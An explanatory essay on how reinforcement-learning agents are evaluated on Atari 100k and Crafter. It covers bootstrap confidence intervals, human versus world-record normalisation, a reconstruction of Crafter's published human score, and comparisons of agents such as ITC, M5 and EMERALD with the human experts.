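Training the same agent twice rarely gives the same result, because the agent explores partly at random and early luck can improve the rest of its training. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* lists the median and the best of five runs for each version of its agent. In Asterix, one version scored 1,128 in its median run and 2,313 in its best.

Most papers nevertheless report three to five runs per game and compare the averages as if they were exact. Agarwal and colleagues propose a confidence interval, calculated with a method called the stratified bootstrap:

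1. For each game, draw runs at random from those available, putting each one back before drawing the next. From five runs, draw five. Some will turn up twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the IQM, or whichever measure is of interest, from the runs drawn.
3. Repeat this many times (Agarwal and colleagues use 50,000), and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

"Stratified" means the runs are redrawn separately within each game, so every game keeps its weight. The method works because the redrawn sets vary about as much as the results would if a researcher repeated the whole experiment. Agarwal and colleagues checked this on an agent they had trained 200 times per game. With about ten runs per game, the intervals contained the true value as often as they should, but with three runs they were too narrow.

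Intervals for single games need far more runs, at least about 20 to 30. *NASDAQ* (2026) gives an example with five runs, in which an agent called SPR averaged 180 points in Bank Heist, with an interval from 34 to 432. On the human-normalised scale, the interval is 0.03 to 0.57, or from almost no skill to more than half the tester's, and the true uncertainty is probably larger.

To find out how this uncertainty had affected published results, Agarwal and colleagues retrained well-known agents 100 times on each game in Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games with 100,000 steps each. They ran one agent another 100 times per game, bringing the total to 18,200 training runs. They then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from this pool to see what a laboratory with only a few runs might have reported.

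The medians in the original papers were poor estimates, some far too high and others far too low. For example, the agent DER may well be better than OTR, although the published figures ranked OTR higher. The median is also biased when there are few runs. SPR's expected median was 0.03 higher with five runs than with 100, which is more than a third of its lead over the next agent. Researchers would need about 50 to 100 runs per game to estimate a median accurately. The IQM needs far fewer, which is the main argument for it.

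Some gains came from the scoring procedure. *CURL*, for example, reported the best of ten evaluations during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it scored far above CURL's published result. The human tester's scores are plain averages, so the comparison with the human presumably favoured the agent as well.

Two agents can differ in performance even when their confidence intervals overlap. With five runs, the interval for SPR's lead over DER includes zero, but with many more runs the lead is clear. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend calculating an interval for the difference itself. They also advise against simply labelling a result "significant" or "not significant".

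The interval doesn't account for uncertainty from the choice of games or from the human scores. It is computed with the 26 games fixed, and when Agarwal and colleagues resampled the games as well as the runs on the larger Atari benchmark, the intervals became much wider. It also uses each human score as an exact constant, so training an agent 100 times will narrow the interval around its IQM without making the human score of 12.1 in Boxing any more certain.

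### From one tester to the world record

A normalised score above 1 means only that the agent outscored one professional tester, though many papers call this "superhuman". *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* disputes the word and proposes replacing the tester's score in the formula with the human world record.

The paper uses human records for 58 games from the website TwinGalaxies. The median record is about 44 on the tester's scale, so in half the games the record is at least about 44 times as far above the random score as the professional's score was. The leading agent of the time, an improved DQN called Rainbow, had a median of about 2 on the tester's scale but 0.042 on the record scale, and it beat the record in two games. After retraining under stricter rules, including sticky actions, its median on the record scale fell to 0.026 and it beat one record.

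The change of yardstick does the same to ITC's three games.

| Game | World record | ITC, tester's scale | ITC, record scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 100 | 7.65 | 0.92 |
| Crazy Climber | 219,900 | 3.37 | 0.40 |
| Alien | 251,916 | 0.07 | 0.002 |

Agarwal and colleagues kept record normalisation out of their main results because agents play for at most 30 minutes, whereas record holders often played for many hours. This is a fair objection, and *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* had tested how much difference the time limit makes. It let games run for up to 100 hours, ending them early only if the agent went five minutes without a reward. The median record-normalised score of its agent, Rainbow-IQN, rose from 0.028 to 0.031, and the number of records it beat rose from one to four. The time limit made a large difference in a few games but explains little of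 the typical gap between agents and record holders.

A record is still an odd definition of "human", since the professional tester averages only 0.13 on the record scale, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). After 200 million frames, that paper's agent, DreamerV3, has a median of 8.3 times the tester's level. Its mean on the record scale is 0.74, or 0.38 if no game may count for more than 1. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues had already recommended this capped record mean in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020). The cap stops a few beaten records from hiding many failures.

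In 2020 Agent57 became the first agent to outscore the human tester in all 57 games. Earlier agents did very well in most games and failed in the rest. MuZero, for example, reached 275 times the human level in Beam Rider but played Venture no better than a random player. It has a higher mean than Agent57, 56.6 to 47.7, and a higher median, but it beat the tester in only 51 games. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues therefore also report a capped mean, which limits each game's score to between 0 and 1. Agent57's capped mean is 1.00 and MuZero's is 0.90. The capped mean equals 1 minus the optimality gap, except that it counts scores below random play as 0.

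Agent57's result is genuine, but it is measured against the tester's scores, which the paper concedes may underestimate what people can do. *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023) counts 18 games in which Agent57 beat the world record, against 16 for the faster agent from *Human-level Atari 200x faster* and 24 for its own. Counting records is a crude measure too. In Asterix, the 2023 paper's agent scored 999,999 against a record of 1,000,000, which counts as a failure. The emulator subtracts a million points from any score that reaches a million, so the agent had probably mastered the game.

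Agent57's reported final scores are the highest points its averaged learning curves reached during training. Agarwal and colleagues warn that taking a maximum biases a result upwards. This bias matters most in games where the agent only just beat the human score.

The statistical advice has been adopted more widely than the new reference score. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) reports the mean, median, IQM and optimality gap with bootstrap intervals, but defines 1 as the usual human reference score. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, from the same month, uses the IQM with intervals and still treats any score above 1 as superhuman.

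### Atari 100k, from 2019 to 2026

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* set the limit of 100,000 steps per game and introduced the SimPLe agent. SimPLe's mean human-normalised score was 0.33 and its median was 0.13, according to *Transformer-based World Models Are Happy With 100k Interactions* (2023). Two years after SimPLe, EfficientZero, the agent from *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, scored above 1 on both.

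*Bigger, Better, Faster* followed in 2023 with BBF, an agent that has no world model and achieved an IQM above 1.0. BBF relies on a large network and frequent updates, eight for every step in the game, compared with one for every four steps in DQN. The benchmark limits only the number of steps, not the amount of computing.

The results from 2026 are hard to compare because papers quote different measures and sometimes different scores for the same agent. DreamerV3 has a mean of 1.12 in Kim and colleagues' table and 1.25 in *NASDAQ*, probably because its published results changed between versions. *From Observations to Events* (Peng, Li and colleagues, January 2026) reports gains of 10 to 45% over existing world-model agents. For Atari, it presents the mean first and highlights a 55% improvement in Breakout. A 55% gain on Simulus's Breakout score would alone add 0.11 to the mean.

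ITC followed in May, with an IQM of 1.092 and an optimality gap of 0.376, compared with 0.990 and 0.412 for Simulus, which it builds on. Kim and colleagues give no intervals with these figures, and ITC outscores Simulus in 15 of the 26 games, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Their table also leaves out EfficientZero, whose mean and median, published in 2021, are both higher than ITC's.

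Later results have not beaten ITC's IQM. In June, the agent in *NASDAQ* had a mean of 0.93. In November, Feigenbaum and colleagues combined five copies of BBF that pool their estimates and got an IQM of 0.96, compared with 0.84 for a single BBF. Their BBF scores below the original because they used only two updates per step to save computation. The combined agent did better than the single BBF in 15 of the 26 games but needed about eight times as much computation.

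### Above human on average, below human in half the games

ITC's normalised scores on individual games don't fit the impression, given by its IQM of 1.092, that it plays slightly better than a person.

| Normalised score | Games |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Private Eye 0.01, Seaquest 0.03, Frostbite 0.05, Alien 0.07, Amidar 0.08 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | Ms. Pac-Man 0.12, Asterix 0.17, Hero 0.19, Q*bert 0.23, Battle Zone 0.32, Bank Heist 0.48 |
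| 0.5 to 1 | Chopper Command 0.59, Kung-Fu Master 0.88 |
| 1 to 2 | Freeway 1.08, Up'n Down 1.11, Pong 1.11 |
| 2 to 4 | Gopher 2.19, Assault 2.37, Breakout 2.56, Demon Attack 2.56, Road Runner 3.00, Kangaroo 3.24, Crazy Climber 3.37 |
| Above 4 | James Bond 4.01, Krull 4.54, Boxing 7.65 |

ITC beats the tester in 13 games and loses in 13. Its human-normalised score averages 2.98 in the games it wins and 0.25 in the games it loses. The score is close to 1, or about human level, in very few games.

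The IQM is above 1 for two reasons. First, it discards the lowest quarter of the runs, which must come mostly from the six or seven games at the top of the table, so it would barely change if ITC played its six worst games no better than a random player. Second, the large wins in the middle half outweigh the losses. Asterix, Hero, Q*bert and Battle Zone are below 0.35, but Gopher, Assault, Breakout and Demon Attack are above 2. Averaging the middle 14 game scores gives 1.13, close to the published figure, which is computed from individual runs.

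In the optimality gap, wins can't offset losses. The 13 wins add nothing to it, however large they are, and the 13 losses have an average shortfall of 0.75. Averaged over all 26 games, this gives a gap of 0.376.

Feigenbaum and colleagues say the 26 games don't require advanced exploration, but one of them is Private Eye, which Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues count among the hard ones because an agent may need hundreds of actions to find its first reward. The human scored 69,571 on Private Eye and ITC scored 726. A score five times ITC's would still be only 0.05 on the human-normalised scale, and the improvement would not change the IQM.

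The number of games in which an agent beats the human has hardly changed in five years. EfficientZero beat the human in 14 games in 2021, BBF in 12 in 2023, and Simulus and ITC in 13 each. The papers differ in how they score their agents, so a difference of one or two games means little. The rise in IQM from DreamerV3's 0.487 to ITC's 1.092 has not produced an agent that can learn most of these games to the tester's level in 100,000 steps.

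## How Crafter's human score was made

Hafner (2021) released Crafter's code and the results of all 100 episodes that the human experts played, so anyone can recalculate the human score and see how each step of the calculation affects it. Most human scores on Atari are available only as averages, so nobody can check how a tester arrived at them.

### The rules of the game

Crafter is a simplified, two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Each episode takes place in a new world, a grid of 64 by 64 cells with grassland, forests, lakes, mountains and caves. The player sees only the nine by seven cells around it, about 1.5% of the map, so it has to remember where it last saw a lake.

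The player starts with nine points each of health, food, water and energy. Food, water and energy run down steadily, and health falls when any of them reaches zero. A player that never drinks runs out of water after about 190 steps and dies some 150 steps later. Night falls every 300 steps, when the picture goes dark and grainy and more zombies appear. A zombie normally takes two points of health, but it takes seven from a sleeping player, so a player who sleeps in the open may die. Walking into lava is fatal.

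On each step, the player chooses one of 17 actions. It can do nothing, sleep, move in one of four directions, place one of four objects (stone, table, furnace or plant) or make one of six tools (a pickaxe or sword of wood, stone or iron). The remaining action chops, mines, drinks, eats or attacks, depending on what is in front of the player. An action has no effect if the player lacks the materials for it.

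The reward has no separate penalty for death, because losing all nine health points, at 0.1 each, already lowers the return by 0.9. A player that unlocks all 22 achievements, at +1 each, and then dies has a return of 21.1.

Some achievements, such as drinking water or defeating a zombie, have no prerequisites, while collecting a diamond takes a chain of ten achievements. The table lists the quantities from the game's code and the share of the experts' episodes in which the player reached each step.

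| Achievement | What it requires | Experts' success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | A tree | 100% |
| Place table | 2 wood | 100% |
| Make wood pickaxe | 1 wood, beside a table | 100% |
| Collect stone | Wood pickaxe | 100% |
| Make stone pickaxe | 1 wood and 1 stone, beside a table | 78% |
| Collect coal | Wood pickaxe | 86% |
| Collect iron | Stone pickaxe | 53% |
| Place furnace | 4 stone | 32% |
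| Make iron pickaxe | 1 wood, 1 coal and 1 iron, beside a table and a furnace | 26% |
| Collect diamond | Iron pickaxe | 12% |

Working up to an iron pickaxe takes only five pieces of wood, five of stone, one of coal and one of iron, but it is hard to find them all while staying fed and alive. Players can't pick a table up again, so a player who finds iron far from the first table needs more wood for a second one. The experts found iron in 53 episodes but never made the iron pickaxe in 27 of them. Diamonds are also rare. The game puts them in about 0.6% of the mountain cells that could hold one, and a world may have none.

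Eating a home-grown plant is even harder, although it has few prerequisites. The player searches the grass for a sapling, with a 10% chance of finding one on each attempt, and plants it. The plant takes just over 300 steps to ripen and grows only while the player is fairly near. If a cow or zombie stands next to it before it ripens, the plant is destroyed. The experts planted a sapling in 24 episodes and ate a ripe plant in 8.

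### From 22 success rates to one score

The success rate for an achievement is the share of episodes, over the whole million steps of training, in which the agent unlocked it at least once. The Crafter score S combines the 22 success rates:

S = exp((1/22) Σ ln(1 + sᵢ)) − 1

Here sᵢ is the success rate for achievement i in percent. The formula adds one to each success rate, takes the logarithm, averages the 22 logarithms, then exponentiates the average and subtracts one. The result is a geometric mean with an offset of one. Without the offset, a single achievement that the agent never unlocked would reduce the score to zero.

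Hafner chose a geometric mean because the achievements differ so much in difficulty. Collecting a diamond in 1% of episodes instead of none is a more meaningful advance than collecting wood in 95% instead of 90%, but an ordinary average would count the wood improvement five times as much. With the geometric mean, the diamond improvement adds ln 2 − ln 1 = 0.69 to the sum of logarithms and the wood improvement adds ln 96 − ln 91 = 0.05, so the diamond improvement counts about 13 times as much. Achievements with low success rates automatically get more weight, so nobody has to decide in advance which ones are hard.

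The formula takes success rates as percentages. Entering the experts' rates as fractions (0.86 instead of 86) gives a score of 60% instead of 52%, because the formula adds 1 to each rate, and that 1 is much larger relative to a fraction than to a percentage. The code prints a warning when every input is 1 or less.

Hafner concedes that the score measures something agents optimise only indirectly, because they train on the reward, which counts every achievement equally. An agent with limited capacity may earn the most reward by mastering the easy achievements and ignoring the hard ones, so agents can rank differently by reward and by score.

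In Hafner's first Crafter experiments, the Rainbow agent unlocked an average of 5.2 achievements per training episode and the PPO agent unlocked 4.6, calculated by adding up their success rates. Yet PPO has the higher score, 4.6% to Rainbow's 4.3%. Rainbow planted saplings in 94% of its episodes but almost never got beyond wooden tools, while PPO collected stone in 3% of its episodes and occasionally found coal. Whether PPO is the better player depends on how much those rare successes are worth. On Crafter's PyPI page, Hafner asks researchers to report the success rates and the score, not the reward.

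### The experts' 100 episodes

Hafner's five experts had instructions and hours of practice. By contrast, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, gave 24 adults and 26 children up to 20 minutes with a simplified Crafter and no goal.

The experts' 100 episodes add up to 61,902 steps, about 6% of an agent's training budget. The average episode lasted 619 steps, the shortest 162 and the longest 3,143. None came near the 10,000-step limit, so the limit can't have lowered the human score. The five episodes in which an expert unlocked all 22 achievements lasted between 1,655 and 3,143 steps, so completing the game took far longer than the experts usually survived.

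The experts played through a program that shows a 600 by 600 pixel picture by default, while the agents get 64 by 64. The program also runs at five steps a second by default and doesn't wait for the player, so a person who stops to think loses steps doing nothing. The game does wait for an agent to choose each action. Hafner doesn't report whether the experts kept these settings. If they did, an average episode took about two minutes.

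The paper gives the experts a score of 50.5%, but their 22 success rates add up to 13.9 achievements per episode, or 63% of the total. (This sum and the others in this section that use the experts' success rates are not in the paper, but they can be checked against its table.) Putting the same success rates into the score formula gives about 52%. This is lower than 63% because low success rates reduce the score more than they reduce a plain average. The two rarest achievements, the diamond and the plant, account for about a third of the gap between the two figures. Without them, the plain average would be 68.5% and the formula would give 61%.

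Some of the experts' low success rates probably have little to do with skill. They picked up a sapling in 67 of their 100 episodes but planted one in only 24, while a program pressing buttons at random planted one in 45% of its episodes. They made a wood sword in 45 episodes, although it takes only one piece of wood and they had a table in every episode. A player who expects to make a stone sword soon has no reason to make a wood one first.

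If the experts had planted a sapling in every episode where they collected one, and had always made the wood sword, the formula would give 56.5% instead of 52%. Hafner doesn't report whether the experts knew how their play would be scored or were trying to unlock every achievement. An agent receives a reward of +1 for each achievement, so it has an incentive to complete even minor ones like these.

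### Why 50.5 and not 52

Hafner trained each agent from scratch ten times, each time with a different seed, the number that sets the game's random events. He scored each run separately and published the average. The experts had no training runs, so he divided their 100 episodes at random into five groups of 20 and treated each group as a run. The table gives each group's results, recalculated from the published data.

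| Group | Score | Average return | Return in the first episode | Episodes with a diamond | Episodes with a plant eaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.2% | 12.0 | 12.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 47.1% | 12.5 | 13.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 57.7% | 13.7 | 12.1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 56.6% | 13.6 | 17.1 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 52.1% | 13.0 | 17.1 | 3 | 2 |

The five scores average 50.5%, with a standard deviation of 6.8, which are the published figures. The average is lower than the 52% from all 100 episodes together because, under the formula, a group that happens to have a very low success rate loses more than a group with a high one gains.

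Eating a plant shows this most clearly. Nobody in the first group did it, and if they had done it in one of their 20 episodes, the group's score would have been 42.6% instead of 39.2%. The third group ate three plants, but that did not make up for the first group's zero. Averaging the logarithms of the five groups' success rates for this achievement gives the equivalent of a 5.5% success rate, although the experts ate a plant in 8% of their episodes.

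Scoring small groups of episodes therefore lowers the score on average, and an agent's runs contain many more episodes. At the experts' average episode length, a million steps would be about 1,600 episodes, and an achievement with a true success rate of 8% would almost never have a measured rate of zero over that many. So 52% is arguably the fairer figure to compare with an agent's score, although the difference is small compared with a standard deviation of 6.8.

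The standard deviation after the ± describes how much separate training runs differ for an agent, but how much random groups of 20 episodes differ for the experts. Each group may mix the play of several people, so the figure doesn't measure how much one expert differed from another. Five experts of equal skill could have produced a similar spread, and the results file doesn't record who played which episode.

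### The return of 14.3

The paper also reports an average return of 14.3 ± 2.3 for the experts, which can't be the average over all 100 episodes. They unlocked 13.9 achievements per episode, and the health they lost by dying should lower the return to about 13. The 100 published returns average 13.0.

The code explains the difference, though the paper doesn't. For each run, the script that prints the returns takes the return of the first episode that ended within the last 100,000 steps. Each group of human episodes contains at most 15,195 steps, so for the experts this is the first episode in each group. Those five returns are 12.1, 13.1, 12.1, 17.1 and 17.1, which average exactly 14.3 with a standard deviation of 2.3.

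The published human return therefore comes from five episodes, two of which happened to be good. This looks like a coding mistake, since the paper describes an average over the last 100,000 steps. The same line of code picks one episode per run for the agents, so each agent's published return comes from ten episodes.

The experts' average return is 59% of the maximum of 22, while the published figure is 65%. An agent with an average return of 13.5 would beat the experts' average but fall short of the number that papers usually compare agents with.

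### During training or after it

The most important difference between the human score and an agent's score is that the experts were scored after they had practiced, while an agent is scored from its first episode, when its actions are still more or less random.

A training-wide measurement scores an agent on all its training episodes. An end-of-training evaluation scores only the finished agent, either on new episodes or on the last stretch of training. Hafner's paper uses the first for its score and the second for its return, which is meant to cover the last 100,000 steps. The human figures for score and return both describe players who have finished practising.

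A simple invented agent gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose that its success rate for every achievement starts at zero and rises in a straight line over the million steps, and that its episodes are all the same length. Its average success rate over training is then half its final one. If it ends with exactly the same success rates as the experts, it gets these scores:

| Agent's success rates at the end of training | End-of-training score | Training-wide score |
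|---|---|---|
| Same as the experts' | 52% | 26% |
| 100% for every achievement | 100% | 50% |

In the first row, the agent plays as well as the experts by the end but gets half their score. In the second row, it unlocks all 22 achievements in every episode by the end, which no expert came close to doing, but its score of 50.0% is still half a percentage point below the published human score.

Real agents don't improve at a constant rate, and the penalty depends on the shape of the learning curve. An agent that reached the experts' success rates after 100,000 steps and stayed there would score about 49%. One that began to find diamonds only after 800,000 steps, and worked up to the experts' 12% by the end, would have a diamond success rate of 1.2% over the whole of training. Agents usually learn the hard achievements last, so averaging over training lowers those success rates most, and the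 geometric mean gives them the most weight.

Episode length also matters, because the success rate is averaged over episodes, not steps. An agent that dies quickly at first has many short, poor episodes early in training. If the invented agent's episodes grew steadily from 200 steps to 600, its success rates over all of training would be 41% of its final rates instead of 50%.

Scoring agents over all of training is still reasonable. Hafner counts every training episode on purpose, so that agents have to learn from little data. The measure also suits agents that train without any reward from the game, because they may try something a few times and then stop, which an evaluation at the end of training would miss. It is fair for comparing two agents with each other, because both agents' early mistakes count.

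The comparison with people is flawed because only the agent's score includes the episodes it played while learning. A score of 26% against the experts' 50.5% could mean that the agent plays much worse than they do, or that it needed the whole budget to learn to play equally well. We can't tell which from the score alone. Counting the learning period also helps explain how an agent can overtake the experts on return, which papers usually measure late in training, while it is still well behind them on score.

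A researcher can remove the difference on the agent's side by applying the score formula only to the last 100,000 steps, or by having the finished agent play a few hundred new episodes. The second method takes extra steps that don't count towards the budget, but it lets the agent stop exploring, as the experts presumably had by the time Hafner recorded them. Removing the difference on the human side would require scoring the experts' practice too, and Hafner published no results from those hours.

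## Agents against the human experts on Crafter, 2021 to 2026

When Hafner released Crafter in 2021, the strongest agent he tested, DreamerV2, scored 10.0% after the standard one million steps, a fifth of the experts' 50.5%. The best score has since more than tripled, and agents have overtaken the experts on return. The table gives score and return at one million steps.

| Player | Year | Game | Return, % of maximum | Crafter score |
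|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | Crafter | 53.2% | 14.5% |
| Curious Replay | 2023 | Crafter | not reported | 19.4% |
| Δ-IRIS | 2024 | Crafter | 35.0% | 9.3% |
| M5 | 2025 | Craftax-Classic | 67.4% | 27.9% |
| ITC | 2026 | Craftax-Classic | 72.5% | 35.6% |
| Human experts | 2021 | Crafter | 65.0% | 50.5% |

Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues built M5 and tested it on Craftax-Classic, a reimplementation of Crafter (*Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL*, 2025). Craftax-Classic runs about 250 times faster than the original, according to *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Kim and colleagues tested ITC on Craftax-Classic as well.

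ITC's 35.6% from May 2026 still appears to be the highest published score at this budget for an agent that learns from scratch. *Embodied Graph* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) describes an agent trained on Crafter for one million steps. Every 50 steps, a small world model that represents the game as a graph of objects picks an object to approach or act on, and a large DreamerV3 carries out the choice. The paper reports that the agent beat DreamerV3 but does not compare it with M5 or ITC.

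### What each agent changed

DreamerV2 learns a world model that compresses each screen image and predicts how the compressed version will change. It then practises only in games simulated by that model. DreamerV3 has the same basic design, with changes that keep learning stable across very different games. It scored 14.5% on Crafter with a network of about 200 million parameters. In *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a much smaller DreamerV3 scored about 8% with the same number of steps.

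DreamerV3 usually trains its world model on stored past steps picked at random. Curious Replay changes this by picking some steps more often than others. Dedieu and colleagues observe that this helps with only a few achievements, so it raises the score but not the return.

Dedieu and colleagues began with a weaker design similar to an agent called IRIS. Its world model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, and it processes the screen as a series of tokens, numbers that each stand for part of an image. They improved the design in four steps.

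| Agent | Change from the one before | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Starting point: practises only in imagined games | 31.9% | 5.0% |
| M2 | Also learns directly from its real games | 43.4% | 8.9% |
| M3 | Cuts the image into small squares and turns each into a token | 58.9% | 19.4% |
| M4 | Stores each new kind of square as it looks, permanently | 65.0% | 25.6% |
| M5 | Predicts all the squares of the next frame at once | 67.4% | 27.9% |

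M3 learns its tokens during training, so a token's meaning can shift slightly and the world model has to keep adjusting. M4 prevents this by keeping a list of squares. When a new square is unlike any on the list, M4 adds it and never alters it afterwards.

Dedieu and colleagues removed the changes from M5 one at a time to check that each mattered. Without real games to learn from, M5's score fell to 18.8%. M5 normally waits 200,000 steps before practising in imagined games. Without the wait, its score fell to 12.9%, because practice in an untrained world model is misleading.

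The tokens matter most. Crafter draws its screen as a 9-by-9 grid of squares, each 7 pixels wide in this version, and M5 cuts the image along the same lines. When it cut the image into squares 5 pixels wide instead, the score was 18.3%, and with squares 9 pixels wide it was 10.1%. So part of M5's efficiency comes from its designers' knowledge of the game, which the agent didn't have to learn.

Dedieu and colleagues also built an agent that beat DreamerV3 without a world model. After 15 minutes of training on one graphics processor, it had a return of 55.5% and a score of 16.8%. Without its small memory of earlier frames, its score fell to 8.3%.

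ITC adds two things to M5. M5's world model numbers the squares of recent frames in one long sequence, so it has to learn which squares are neighbours, whereas ITC gives each square a row, a column and a time. ITC also adds the copying step, which reuses pieces of the previous frame. On Crafter, it copies only in the middle of the screen, because new scenery appears at the edges and the inventory is at the bottom. This restriction again relies on the designers' knowledge of the game.

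Most of the gain came from the positions, although Kim and colleagues presented the copying step as their main idea. M5 scored 27.2% with the same settings as ITC, 33.9% with the positions added, and 35.6% with the copying step added as well. Kim and colleagues describe the gain from copying as statistically significant, but it is 1.7 points and the standard errors of the two scores combine to about 1.4. They also tried four values for one of the copying step's settings and got scores from 31.4% to 35.6%, three of them below the 33.9% that the agent scored without copying. The published score is the best of the four, so it probably overstates the benefit a little.

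### Ahead on return, behind on score

M5 was the first agent to beat the experts' published return of 65.0%, but Dedieu and colleagues point out that its score was still far below the experts'. The published return comes from only five episodes. The experts averaged 59% over all 100 of their episodes, which M3 had already matched and M4 had exceeded.

An agent can beat the human experts on return but trail them on score, because only the score gives extra weight to rare achievements. The clearest example is the largest version of DreamerV3 after ten million steps, because *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* reports its success rate for every achievement. Those rates describe its play after training, and the experts' rates describe their play after practice.

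DreamerV3 unlocked an average of 16.3 achievements per episode, compared with the experts' 13.9. But it scored 39.6%, while the experts' success rates give a score of 52%. The experts made an iron pickaxe in 26% of episodes, made an iron sword in 22% and collected a diamond in 12%, while DreamerV3 never did any of these. The experts ate a plant in 8% of episodes, compared with 0.8% for DreamerV3. If DreamerV3 had matched the experts on these four achievements alone, its score would have been about 65%.

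At one million steps, timing is a second reason. Kim and colleagues measured ITC's return over the last 50,000 steps, when it played best, but its score covers every episode from the start of training. After 500,000 steps, ITC had a return of 63.1% and a score of 20.1%. In the second half of training, its return rose by 9 points and its score by more than 15.

Kim and colleagues don't report a score for the last stretch of training alone, but it can be roughly estimated from agents with similar returns. ITC's final return was 15.9 points per episode. The large DreamerV3, with a return of 15.4, scored 39.6% when measured after training, and another agent with a return of 16.8 scored 58.1%. The experts' 52% lies between those two scores. So by the end of training, ITC may have been about as good as the experts even on the benchmark's own measure, or it may have been well behind.

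### Ten million steps

EMERALD, the agent from *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers*, scored 58.1% on Crafter. In 2025 it became the first agent to beat the human experts' score within ten million steps, ten times the standard budget.

| Player | Return, out of 22 | Score | Network size |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, medium | 14.0 | 34.9% | 37 million parameters |
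| DreamerV3, extra large | 15.4 | 39.6% | 200 million |
| Δ-IRIS | 16.1 | 42.5% | 25 million |
| EMERALD | 16.8 | 58.1% | 30 million |
| Human experts, as published | 14.3 | 50.5% | |

DreamerV3 compresses each image so heavily that small details disappear. Pictures reconstructed from its compressed images were sometimes missing diamonds and skeletons' arrows, so the agent couldn't always see the diamonds it needed to collect. EMERALD keeps a 4 by 4 grid of features for each image, which preserves more detail and roughly where things are. It predicts the next frame in three passes, and later passes can correct mistakes from earlier ones. It also replaces DreamerV3's memory with a transformer, which can look further back.

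Neither change does much without the other. DreamerV3 with the grid scored 40.4%, and EMERALD without it scored 31.8%, less than the medium DreamerV3. EMERALD with the grid scored 58.1%, probably because a good memory helps little when the image has already lost the details the agent needs to remember.

EMERALD's return is only 0.7 points higher than Δ-IRIS's, but its score is 15.6 points higher. Almost all of the difference in score comes from iron tools. EMERALD made the iron pickaxe and the iron sword each in about 42% of its episodes, while Δ-IRIS never made the pickaxe and made the sword in 1.6%. Without either tool, EMERALD could not have collected diamonds, and its score would have been about 40%.

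The zeros for Δ-IRIS may be partly bad luck. All 22 of its success rates are multiples of 1/64, so they probably come from only 64 episodes. An achievement with a true success rate of 1% would be missed in all 64 about half the time. Collecting a diamond in just one of them would have raised its score by nearly two points.

### People and EMERALD, achievement by achievement

EMERALD has a higher success rate than the experts on 16 of the 22 achievements. The table shows the eleven achievements with the largest differences, along with eating a plant. On the other ten, the success rates differ by at most nine percentage points.

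| Achievement | Experts | EMERALD |
|---|---|---|
| Collect diamond | 12% | 0.5% |
| Eat plant | 8% | 0.1% |
| Place plant | 24% | 99.9% |
| Place furnace | 32% | 96.2% |
| Make wood sword | 45% | 98.8% |
| Defeat skeleton | 31% | 82.3% |
| Collect sapling | 67% | 99.9% |
| Make iron sword | 22% | 41.6% |
| Wake up | 73% | 92.2% |
| Collect iron | 53% | 71.2% |
| Make stone pickaxe | 78% | 93.7% |
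| Make iron pickaxe | 26% | 41.5% |

The experts lead substantially only in the two hardest achievements, and those leads are wider than they appear in the table. The experts ate a ripe plant in a third of the episodes in which they planted a sapling. EMERALD planted a sapling in almost every episode but ate the ripe plant in only about one in a thousand. The experts found a diamond in 46% of the episodes in which they had an iron pickaxe, compared with about 1% for EMERALD.

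EMERALD is better than the experts at preparing for the hardest achievements but far worse at finishing them. It gets its point as soon as it plants, and seems to have learned little about tending the plant while it ripens. If it had matched the experts on diamonds and plants, its score would have been about 71%.

### Were the experts trying to do the same thing?

Some of the experts' low rates are hard to attribute to a lack of skill. A furnace needs only stone and a nearby table, and the experts collected stone in every episode, but they built a furnace in only 32 of 100. Furnaces are useful only for making iron tools, and the experts found no iron in 47 episodes, so in those episodes they had no reason to build one. EMERALD built a furnace in 96% of its episodes but made an iron pickaxe in only 41.5%, so many of its furnaces served no purpose except to earn the point.

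The same goes for the sapling and the wood sword, and perhaps for skeletons. Skeletons are dangerous and drop nothing useful, so a player who wants to survive avoids them, but an agent that gets a point for killing its first one has a reason to take the risk.

If the experts had collected a sapling, planted it, made a wood sword and built a furnace as often as EMERALD did, and their other rates had stayed the same, their score under Crafter's formula would have been about 61.6% instead of 52%. That is higher than EMERALD's 58.1%.

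That is a generous assumption, because a player who spends time looking for saplings has less left for finding iron. The more cautious correction, which changes only the planting and the wood sword, gives 56.5% and leaves EMERALD slightly ahead. Whether EMERALD or the experts score higher therefore depends on how the experts would have played if they had been trying for achievements, which is unknown.

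EMERALD wasn't trained to maximize the score either, but its training reward gave it an incentive to do every easy task. The experts may have played the way people usually play such games, working towards better tools and the diamond. Their relatively high diamond rate fits this explanation. A researcher could test it by repeating the recordings with players who had read the list of achievements and knew that each one counted.

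### Billions of steps

If an agent still couldn't find diamonds after practically unlimited training, that would suggest the method lacked some ability. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained an agent on Craftax-Classic for 100 billion steps in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*. The agent used PPO, a standard method from 2017 that Hafner had also tested, with no world model or memory. It received a symbolic description of what was in each square instead of the picture.

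Naderi and colleagues publish success rates at several points in training but no scores. The second column shows scores calculated from those rates with the score formula.

| Steps so far | Score | Collect diamond | Eat plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 million | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 million | 57% | 0.7% | 0% |
| 1 billion | 75% | 14.9% | 3.3% |
| 10 billion | 87% | 30.5% | 20.3% |
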